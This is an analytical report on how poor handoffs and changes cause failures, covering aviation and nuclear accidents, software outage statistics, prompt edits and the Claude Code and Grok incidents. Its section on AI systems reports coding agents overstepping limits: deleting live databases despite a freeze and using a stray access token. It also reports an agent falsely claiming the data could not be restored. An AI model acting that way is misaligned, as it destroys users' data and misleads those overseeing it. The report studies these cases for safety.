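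Much of what the crew had learned did not reach anyone else. The captain's log entry covered conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light. It omitted the stall warning, the pitching and the use of the cutoff switches, which were back in their normal positions after the landing. The engineer in Jakarta therefore followed the procedure for conflicting altitude readings, cleaned the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. That procedure did not require checking the sensor's values. The captain also filed an online safety report, which the airline's safety department acknowledged at about 8.30 the next morning, some two hours after the crash.

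A cockpit alert might have made up for the incomplete log. The certified design included an alert for when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. The procedure for that alert would have led the engineer to compare the sensors' values.

The crew of the final flight did not know about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's problems. The captain kept countering the nose-down movements, then passed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived.

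The maintenance errors were the bad calibration and a faulty or missing installation test. The design flaw was that one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, a category that allows up to one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "hazardous" failure is one in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. Boeing's analysis relied on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about three seconds. The crew from Denpasar, who survived, needed 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the remedy.

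Without MCAS, the bad sensor would probably not have brought the aircraft down. Boeing's records for 2001 to 2018 contain 26 cases of the stall warning activating on older 737 models, mostly because of faulty sensors. In 25 of them, the crew turned back, diverted or continued to their destination, and the crew's decision in the other is unknown. This evidence is limited because the list omits Lion Air 610 and so may include only flights that landed.

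The design flaw could also be fatal without a calibration error. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after its left sensor began to give wrong values shortly after take-off. The sensor had read normally on the runway, so it did not have a fixed error like the one on the Lion Air plane.

### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to one reactor's steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979. Emergency pumps started automatically, but two closed valves blocked their water. The plant's licence required those valves to be open whenever the reactor ran. Staff had closed them two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. Investigators never established whether the staff forgot to reopen them or someone closed them again later.

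Fourteen seconds into the accident at Three Mile Island, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that staff did not systematically check the valves when shifts changed. A supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so one more light would hardly have stood out. Checking the valves against a written list at the end of the test, and again at each shift change, would have caught any left closed.

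An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome. Most of the damage occurred because a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The relief valve's light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the cooling on, but it considered "operator error" an inadequate explanation because it ignored why they were confused.

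The closed valves are therefore a clear example of a failed handoff and a poor example of one that caused a disaster.

### What Bainbridge and Reason explain

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people struggle to supervise automatic systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens, and they lose skills they seldom use. They also need time to learn what a system is doing before they can control it. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

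Her account fits the Helios pilots well. They had checked the pressurisation panel on many flights and almost always found the switch on AUTO, so they had learned to expect it there. Once the horn sounded, they had minutes to understand a system that normally needed no attention.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, the Helios aircraft's memory chip showed that air had been leaking out of the cabin, or too little had been coming in, on at least 42 earlier flights. The computer had kept the cabin at the right pressure by almost closing the outflow valve, but this compensation stopped in manual mode.

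James Reason, who co-wrote the maintenance handbook discussed earlier, was more concerned with decisions made long before an accident. In *Human Error* (1990) he separated active errors from latent ones, which he traced to designers, managers and maintainers. He later called the latent ones *latent conditions*, a broader term than "latent fault" because it includes understaffing and badly written procedures. On this view, an accident happens when several weaknesses combine, most of them present before the operator acts.

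Reason's account explains problems that Bainbridge's does not, such as the repair shop's missing instruction and the vague Boeing procedure. It also explains why blaming the last person to touch the controls does so little to prevent accidents. But nearly every organisation has latent conditions, including those that never have an accident, so their presence cannot be used to predict which organisations will have one.

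### Handoffs in AI systems

A provider that updates a model knows what it changed and which tests it ran, but the deployer may see only the same endpoint and slightly different answers. The provider also cannot know which order-number format a shop's refund function needs. Deployers can miss even a clear announcement if it goes to an inbox that nobody reads, as happens with some notices that a model is about to be withdrawn.

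Maintainers lose knowledge about a system prompt more slowly. Suppose the shop's prompt contains the line "Never promise a delivery date for fridges." Its author, who has since left the company, added it because the warehouse system reports fridges as in stock when they are still at the port. A successor may delete the line as pointless, and the AI system will start making false promises again. A more cautious successor may keep it for years after the warehouse has fixed its system. The prompt contains the instruction but not the reason for it, which a one-sentence comment would supply.

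An AI coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs commands, can take over maintenance. It works from its training, the text it receives and whatever it can look up. If nobody has written down that a database is live, the agent may have no way to tell. The engineer must later take the system back, including changes they did not write and may have only skimmed. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills and hurried takeovers applies almost unchanged to that engineer.

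In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. It then produced an incorrect message that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

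The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes that led to a 13-hour interruption of a cost-tracking service in December 2025. According to the paper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. One employee told the paper that such outages were small but entirely foreseeable. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, arguing that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, but it added a requirement for peer review before changes to live systems.

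In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, described how an agent in the coding tool Cursor had deleted his company's live database in seconds. The agent ran into a problem with login details, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He blamed both Cursor and Railway. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old interface that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Railway changed the interface and recovered the data. Other developers blamed Crane for not keeping a separate backup.

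Poor handoff explains some of these cases better than others. It fits PocketOS best, because neither Crane nor the agent knew what the token could do. It fits Replit badly, because Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze and it deleted the data anyway. A technical block on changes would have helped him, but a better note would not. Amazon's defence depends on how often engineers with the same permissions would have deleted the environment themselves, and nobody has published that comparison.

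### Could any accident be called a poor handoff?

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who knew something useful and did not pass it on. If every such case counts as a poor handoff, the idea can be used to explain almost any accident afterwards but does not help predict one. The Helios report shows that the judgement can vary even within one investigation. In its analysis, the AAIASB decided that leaving the switch on MAN was not an omission, because no instruction required the engineer to move it. But its list of contributing factors includes the "omission" of returning the switch to AUTO.

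The two Lion Air crews can be roughly compared because they flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor. The engineer had told the surviving crew about the sensor, and KNKT thought this helped the captain identify the problem. But that crew also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the aircraft diving, and the first officer on the final flight had a record of difficulty with emergency checklists. With only two flights to compare, nobody can tell how much each of these factors mattered.

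A fair test of whether poor handoffs contribute to accidents needs a definition fixed in advance and a sample that includes handoffs that no accident followed. Researchers could define a complete handoff as a log entry that lists every control the engineer moved and its final position. They could then score the entries for 100 jobs that preceded an accident and 100 similar jobs that did not, without knowing which group each entry came from. If 60 entries in the first group and 57 in the second were incomplete, poor handoffs would explain very little. A large gap would support the hypothesis without proving it, because hurried engineers probably write worse notes and also make more mistakes.

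Researchers can test whether missing knowledge causes a coding agent's failures by running the same task many times. They can give the agent a repair task in 400 copies of an environment and add a note that the database is live to a randomly chosen half of the copies. If the agent deletes the database in 20 of the 200 runs without the note and 6 of the 200 with it, the missing knowledge accounts for about 14 of the 20 deletions. If the two rates were about equal, the cause would be something else, perhaps the agent's permissions or the model itself.

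## What software operations have measured about updates and configuration

Companies that run large computer services log their outages and often their changes. With both logs, they could calculate the chance that a change will cause a failure, which accident investigators can only estimate. But their best-known figures are the shares of outages attributed to each cause, which have the same weaknesses as the equivalent figures for aviation accidents.

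### Counting the causes of outages

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem computers. These machines had duplicates of their main parts so that they could survive the loss of one. Customers reported 166 failures, probably about half of the true number. Gray excluded some disc faults and about a third of the failures, which came from new products with recurring problems. System administration caused 42% of the remaining 107 failures (maintenance 25%, operations 9% and configuration 8%), software faults 25% and hardware 18%.

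The maintenance figure is rough. Gray attributed a failure to maintenance if it happened while someone was maintaining the machine or adding to it. The evidence was usually circumstantial, and some of those machines would have failed anyway. But Gray suspected that operators under-reported their own mistakes, which would make the total for administration too low.

Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied 138 user-visible failures at three internet services. Operator error was the leading cause at two of them. At all three, more than half of the operator errors behind these failures were configuration errors, and most operator errors happened during normal maintenance, such as installing software or replacing hardware. At the third service, network faults caused 76% of the failures. Its staff made fewer day-to-day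 changes, but it also had simpler software and more spare machines, so it is hard to tell why it had few operator errors.

Hardware and software components failed more often than operators did, but spare machines usually took over before users noticed. An operator's mistake tended to go into a file that many machines shared, so the spares had the same fault. In one failure, an outside supplier restricted which internet addresses could connect to it and accidentally blocked the service's users. Poor communication between the two companies then slowed the diagnosis. A deployer that relies on a hosted AI model depends on an outside supplier in the same way.

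Google's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of its book on running large services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system but gives no data. The closest published numbers are in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of internal outage reports from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations 31%, or 68% together. The percentages for the eight most common triggers add up to 100%, so Google apparently left rarer triggers out of the total.

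Google also sorted outages by root cause. The largest categories were software (41%), failures in the development process (20%) and complex system behaviour (17%), while poor release planning accounted for only 7%. The two lists are compatible, because installing a new version can trigger an outage whose root cause is a bug in that version. The triggers are closer to this report's definition of change-induced failure, except for changes in user behaviour, which the list records separately (9%). The opening chapter counts a new type of user traffic as a change, but this report treats it as a new condition that may expose an old fault.

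Changes account for an even higher share of software failures in medical devices. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports the US Food and Drug Administration's analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Software failures caused 242 of the recalls, and 192 of those (79%) came from defects introduced in a change after the software's first release. These 192 make up only 6% of all the recalls. The 79% may partly reflect how often manufacturers revised their software, since a device with twenty updates has had many more chances to acquire a defect from an update than from its first release.

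The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, ranks the causes of outages very differently from Google. In its *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) report that power failures are still the leading cause of serious outages. Half of the 754 operators surveyed in 2025 had experienced an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Donnellan and colleagues count human error as a contributor to nine in ten outages, but not as a primary cause. The most common human error is staff not following procedures (Uptime Institute, 2026). Much of the contrast with Google arises because Uptime surveys people who run buildings, generators and cables, while Google's engineers mainly run software.

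### What a figure such as 70% leaves out

Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and has ten outages, seven of them caused by changes. Changes cause 70% of its outages, but the risk per change is only 0.7%. If a second company has the same ten outages but makes only 100 changes a month, changes still cause 70% of its outages, but the risk per change is 7%, ten times as high.

The share of outages caused by changes can also rise while a service improves. If the first company prevents its three other outages by buying better power supplies, changes will cause 100% of those that remain. If it instead halves the number of changes, and the risk per change stays the same, it can expect 3.5 outages from changes and 6.5 in total. Even this estimate is right only if none of the cancelled changes would have prevented an outage, and some of them were probably repairs.

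Seven outages are also too few for a precise estimate. At 95% confidence, they are consistent with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 a month, so the risk per change could be between 0.3% and 1.4%.

Companies that change their systems constantly also have the exposure problem described earlier. If a company made a thousand changes at random times over a month, about 75% of its outages would come within an hour after a change, even if changes caused none of them. Google's engineers presumably did not blame a change just because it came shortly before an outage, but the company's published tables do not include a test for coincidence.

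Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed financial firms' technology changes in 2019 and published the rate at which they caused incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of the changes resulted in an incident. The rate was 3.8% for changes that firms classed as major and 1.5% for emergency changes. There were 13,767 incidents in total, which implies about 860,000 changes. About 14% of the incidents affected customers, so roughly one change in 450 caused a problem for customers.

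In the same review, the share of incidents caused by changes depended heavily on which incidents were counted. Changes were the root cause of 7.4% of incidents that affected customers but 24% of those that firms rated as high-severity, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Moyle, Traill and Tyndall put the share at 17% for the nearly 1,000 "material incidents" reported to the FCA that year. All three figures are far below 70%. Part of the gap may come from changes that firms could not see and so could not identify as causes. Worksmart's *Implementing Technology Change* lists poor visibility of suppliers' changes among the problems the FCA found.

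Repairs to software have much higher error rates. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four large operating systems, including Linux. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, the figure was 39%. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) recounts an earlier estimate by Capers Jones that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex or badly structured programs.

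These rates are not directly comparable with the FCA's, because a wrong fix in an operating system may affect a few users in unusual conditions, while the FCA counted incidents that a firm had noticed and recorded. Yin and colleagues also found that developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This fits the idea that maintainers lack knowledge of the systems they change, but only if such developers made a smaller share of the correct fixes.

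### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It estimates that about a fifth of all websites use the network (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 18 November 2025, much of this traffic failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed explanation the same day.

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request that the model uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

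At 11:05 UTC engineers began to install new database permissions, which were meant to allow finer control over access. The query retrieved the columns of a named table but did not specify the database. This had never mattered, because the query had access to only one database. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying tables in a second database, so it returned their columns too and filled the feature file with duplicates.

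The software that handled web traffic set aside memory for at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the latest version of the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so its explanation of how the file exceeded the limit is incomplete.

An older version of the software, still in use for some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites with rules against bots would have blocked many real people. This fault would have been harder to notice than a crash because the software produced no errors.

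An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time. The network also kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. It did so because engineers were installing the permissions on one part of the database at a time, and a query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part.

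In hindsight, the interruptions were strong evidence about the cause, because old and new permissions had alternated every few minutes under similar traffic, as in an accidental replay test. At 14:24 the engineers stopped distributing new files, and they then installed an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

The permission change caused the failure by exposing two latent faults, the vague query and the crash at the limit. Nobody had changed the model or the software that crashed. Rolling out the permissions gradually gave little protection, because each new feature file went to every machine within minutes. Cloudflare responded with several reforms, including stricter checks on its own configuration files.

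To keep their websites online during the outage, some customers moved them off Cloudflare, which removed its protection against attacks. A security specialist told Krebs on Security that several well-known sites had done this over about eight hours.

### The US outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages interrupted email, flights, banking and a classified government network in the United States. A common explanation was that organisations had rushed to install software patches for security flaws found by AI models. Microsoft's monthly update corrected about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own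 staff with patching.

The evidence differs from one outage to the next. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) covers several of them, and the other two articles add the claims about the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA).

| Outage | What is established | What is only reported or still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email | The service was down for nearly a day. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one undetected for three months and one that appeared the day before | Whether a security patch introduced either bug |
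| Federal Aviation Administration | A router problem in Arkansas disrupted communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights | Why the router had a problem |
| United Airlines | Several applications for pilots failed for 30 minutes. The airline blamed a technical issue | What the issue was |
| Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay had outages. Apple blamed a technical issue | Whether a patch was involved |
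| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | All three had outages | A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner and unnamed sources blamed faulty patching |
| NSA | An internal classified network went down. Officials ruled out a cyberattack | The same spokesperson and sources blamed faulty patching |

Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had blamed rushed patches in private talks. A spokesperson for Warner, a senior member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a similar claim to Fortune. The two reports may not be independent, since Warner's office could have heard this explanation from the same talks.

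Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said authorities believed the disruptions had occurred because companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. Warner was more cautious and said investigators still needed to "get to the bottom of these incidents". eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) reports that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said there was no proof that the outages were connected. It attributes almost all of them to routine maintenance or software bugs, and quotes academics who also blame ageing systems and cuts in maintenance staff.

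The patching explanation is therefore plausible for the banks and the NSA but unproven for the Microsoft and aviation outages, which disrupted far more people. If each fix has the same small chance of breaking something, eight times as many fixes will cause about eight times as many breakages, even if no one has become more careless. This calculation is crude because Microsoft combines its fixes into a monthly update, so an administrator may install no more packages than before, but each one contains more changes.

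It is less clear whether haste made things worse. In the FCA's data, emergency changes failed slightly less often than changes in general, and the regulator suggested that firms took more care with them. But it is hard for firms to take extra care when hundreds of changes are urgent. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Fortune that teams do not always have time to test every update fully. He still considered the disruption worthwhile and compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Outage counts cannot show whether he is right, because they leave out the break-ins that the patches prevented.

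### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Gray described the same dilemma in 1985. New and recently changed systems failed more often, which suggested leaving them alone. But a Tandem study had found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs whose fixes customers had not installed. It recommended installing a software fix only if the bug was already causing outages, and otherwise waiting for the next major release and testing that carefully.

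This policy made sense partly because most bugs were unlikely to cause trouble a second time by accident. But an attacker can look for a known bug and trigger it on purpose, so the case for waiting is much weaker for security fixes than for ordinary ones.

*Continuous delivery* means keeping software ready for release at all times and releasing changes in small batches. A chapter by Google engineers on the Abseil website explains that engineers can find a fault easily when only a few changes separate one release from the next. Brush (2020), in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, argues that slowing down after an outage can make the next one more likely. According to ACM Queue, Amazon released a change every 11.6 seconds on average in 2011. This figure shows that a large company can work this way, but it doesn't measure how often the releases failed.

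Some evidence suggests that frequent releases are also safer. O'Reilly's *Deployment and Release* refers to research in which teams that deployed more often had a lower *change-failure rate*, the share of deployments that go wrong. The FCA likewise concluded that frequent releases can reduce the likelihood and impact of incidents. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way, because a team with good automated tests can safely release often.

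The change-failure rate is also misleading because it falls when a team splits the same work into more releases, even though users encounter the same faults. Suppose a team writes 100 edits a month and two are faulty. If it releases them all together, its only release fails, and the rate is 100%. If it releases them one at a time, 2 of 100 releases fail, and the rate is 2%.

Small releases make faults easier to fix. If a release contains one edit, engineers know which edit to suspect and can undo it without losing anything else. If it contains 100, Zeller's halving procedure needs about seven tests to find a single faulty edit. Rolling back the whole release is faster, but it also removes the good edits.

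The FCA's figures suggest that splitting major changes into smaller ones reduces incidents only up to a point. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, and the figures imply a rate of about 1.4% for all other changes. If each piece of a split change carried that 1.4% risk, splitting major changes in two would reduce expected incidents from 3.8 to 2.8 per hundred original changes, but splitting them in three would raise the number to 4.2. This is only a rough guide, because the pieces might well be safer than an average change and their incidents less severe. Still, the higher risk of a major change is not enough to prove that many small changes are better.

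The case for small changes is harder to apply to AI systems, partly because some changes, such as a new set of model weights, can't be divided.

AI faults can also take a long time to detect. Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's assistant has 500 conversations a day, and an update to the harness raises the rate of a serious error from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. As calculated earlier, the shop needs about 3,000 conversations with each version to have a good chance of detecting this, which takes six days. If its engineers update the harness every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, each version handles only 1,000 to 1,500 conversations before the next one replaces it. By the time the increase is visible, any of several updates could be the cause.

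## Edits to prompts, settings and serving software

Engineers usually narrow a list of suspect updates to those related to the symptom. If refunds stop working, they look first at recent edits to the refund code. This works less well with a language model, because an instruction about one subject can change the model's answers about another.

### Why a small edit can have distant effects

A new line in a system prompt can affect every reply, whatever the customer asked about. The harness joins the prompt, the conversation so far and the customer's latest message into one sequence of tokens. To produce each token of the reply, the model calculates how much the earlier tokens should influence it and combines them. Headings and paragraphs in the prompt do not keep its instructions separate during this process. Conventional software consists of parts that keep most of their data separate, so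 an engineer who changes how a shop's website calculates delivery charges will not affect refunds unless the two parts share something.

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop receives complaints about its assistant's cold tone and adds the line "Be warm, and agree with customers where you can" to the prompt. The assistant becomes friendlier, but it may also start approving refunds for toasters bought two years ago. The returns policy in the prompt is unchanged, but it now has less influence when a customer argues.

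*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls this problem *entanglement* and summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper discusses models that learn to make predictions from many input signals. If engineers change one signal and retrain the model, the weight on every other signal may change too. Fixing a signal that has always been slightly wrong can make predictions worse, because the model has probably learned to compensate for the error.

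A prompt edit does not change the model's weights, so this kind of entanglement arises each time the model processes the prompt, not during training. This makes it easier to study, because anyone with access to the model can compare its outputs with and without the added line.

### An experiment with generic advice

Commey (2026) ran such a comparison in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, using two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model did three tasks of 30 cases each. The first was to extract facts from a text and return them in JSON, a strict data format, with no other text. The second was to answer questions from a supplied text and cite the source. The third was to follow simple instructions, such as writing a set number of bullet points.

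Commey compared a baseline prompt with four additions: a short wrapper about following instructions, a set of generic rules placed after the task, a full "improved" system prompt, and general advice worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Baseline | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
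| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score for cited answers from 26 to 9. A team that watched only Qwen's total would have missed this, because the total only fell from 50 to 48 of 90 cases. With the full prompt, the total rose to 65 even though the score for cited answers fell by ten.

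Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 is too large to put down to chance, but several of the smaller differences could be chance. Commey treats Llama's drop from 19 to 16 as a sign that even non-conflicting advice can do harm, but a difference of three cases out of 30 is weak evidence for that. The large gains in extraction also reflect problems with the baseline more than the value of the additions, since the baseline prompt often produced JSON wrapped in formatting marks or explanations, which the checks rejected.

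The experiment has other limits. Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks, generated many cases from templates, and ran each case once. The checks for cited answers looked for citation marks and expected words, so a correct answer without a citation counted as a failure. Larger models may be less sensitive to such edits.

The results also suggest that Sculley and colleagues' slogan is too strong for prompts. The wrapper had almost no effect on either model. A prompt edit can affect distant behaviour, but many do not, and it is hard to tell from the wording which ones will. The same generic rules that hurt Qwen's cited answers may have slightly helped Llama's.

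Prompts in commercial use collect many small additions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude. Breunig found many "hotfixes", short passages that apparently corrected problems discovered after release. One told the model that Donald Trump was president, because its training data ended before he took office. Each addition may be sensible, but nobody can test every combination, since just twenty optional lines make more than a million possible prompts.

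Sculley and colleagues saw a similar problem in the settings of older machine-learning systems. A mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of code, yet they found that engineers often treated configuration as an afterthought and might not think it important to test.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic attributed the problems to three changes to the software around the models. The problems also affected two related products that used the same software, but not customers who called the models directly through the API.

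In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the models sometimes worked on a problem for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible so that users could raise it, but most kept the default. On 7 April the company reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff.

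The second change, on 26 March, contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of recent conversations, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. The cached copy expires after a long pause, and the next message then requires processing the whole conversation again. To reduce this processing, engineers decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour.

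A change meant to make sessions cheaper caused the software to delete the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning for that task disappeared. The model went on editing files with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes that the repeated deletions also kept the cache from working, which probably made some sessions more expensive and would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April, after 15 days.

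The third change was an edit to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one test, the word limits had lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

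This is a clear example of entanglement, since an instruction about length made the models write worse code. Anthropic did not explain how. One plausible explanation is that the text between tool calls also helps the model plan, so limiting its length restricts planning to some extent. Anthropic wrote the instruction to suit one model's habits but also gave it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It now plans to give such instructions only to the model that needs them.

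The 3% figure is less precise than it looks. Anthropic did not name the test or give its size, and a drop that small can take thousands of test cases to detect. The figure also came from one of several tests, and the worst result in a group is often partly due to chance. But the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Why reviews and tests missed the faults

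InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's internal tests failed to catch any of the three problems. This is too harsh about the first problem, because the tests did show a loss of quality. The company accepted that loss, misjudging how much users would mind.

The deletion error is the more worrying case because it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which short tests don't include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the error in most command-line sessions, including those engineers used to test the public version. Engineers needed more than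 a week to find the cause after they started looking.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI code reviewer. The reviewer found the error when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The test covered only one error, and the engineers already knew which edits to submit. It did not measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms on harmless edits.

The word limit passed the first set of tests because they measured too narrow a range of abilities. Passing could show only that the edit had not damaged those abilities.

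The changes also made one another harder to diagnose, although only the first two overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. Suppose a developer resumed an old session on 1 April and got poor results. Raising the effort setting by hand would have removed only one of the two causes, so the developer might have concluded that effort was not the problem. For a colleague who always started new sessions, the effort setting would have been the only fault, and raising it would have worked. The third change arrived with a new model six days after the second fault ended, so for many users the model and the prompt changed on the same day.

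Anthropic therefore received complaints that varied with the date, the model and the user's working habits. It began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

Some users doubted parts of Anthropic's explanation. According to InfoQ, one commenter suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten waits. The motive matters for trust in Anthropic but doesn't change what caused the failures. A Reddit user reported that the word-limit instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and built a workaround that seemed to help. InfoQ treats the improvement as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround countered five different behaviours at once, and the improvement was one person's impression, not the result of a controlled comparison.

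Stella Laurenzo's independent audit has much more data, with 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo found less reasoning over time and a shift from researching code before editing it to editing first. Both the lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning could have caused this. A replay that applies one change at a time would separate their effects better than session records from before and after the changes.

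### The two Grok incidents of 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, the bot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's salary and the new name of a streaming service.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, in a statement quoted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It said someone had bypassed the review process for prompt changes and told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

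The explanation fits how quickly the behaviour came and went, but it left out who made the edit, what it contained and how it got past review. Platformer pointed out that Musk often shares claims about the persecution of white South Africans. A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when xAI removed a prompt instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff for adding it.

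It is unclear how far the May edit affected Grok's replies on other subjects. Grok produced a purported text of the edit, but a chatbot can invent such a text. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* quotes one version, which ends with "even if the query is unrelated". If that version is genuine, the irrelevant replies followed the instruction and were not a side effect of it.

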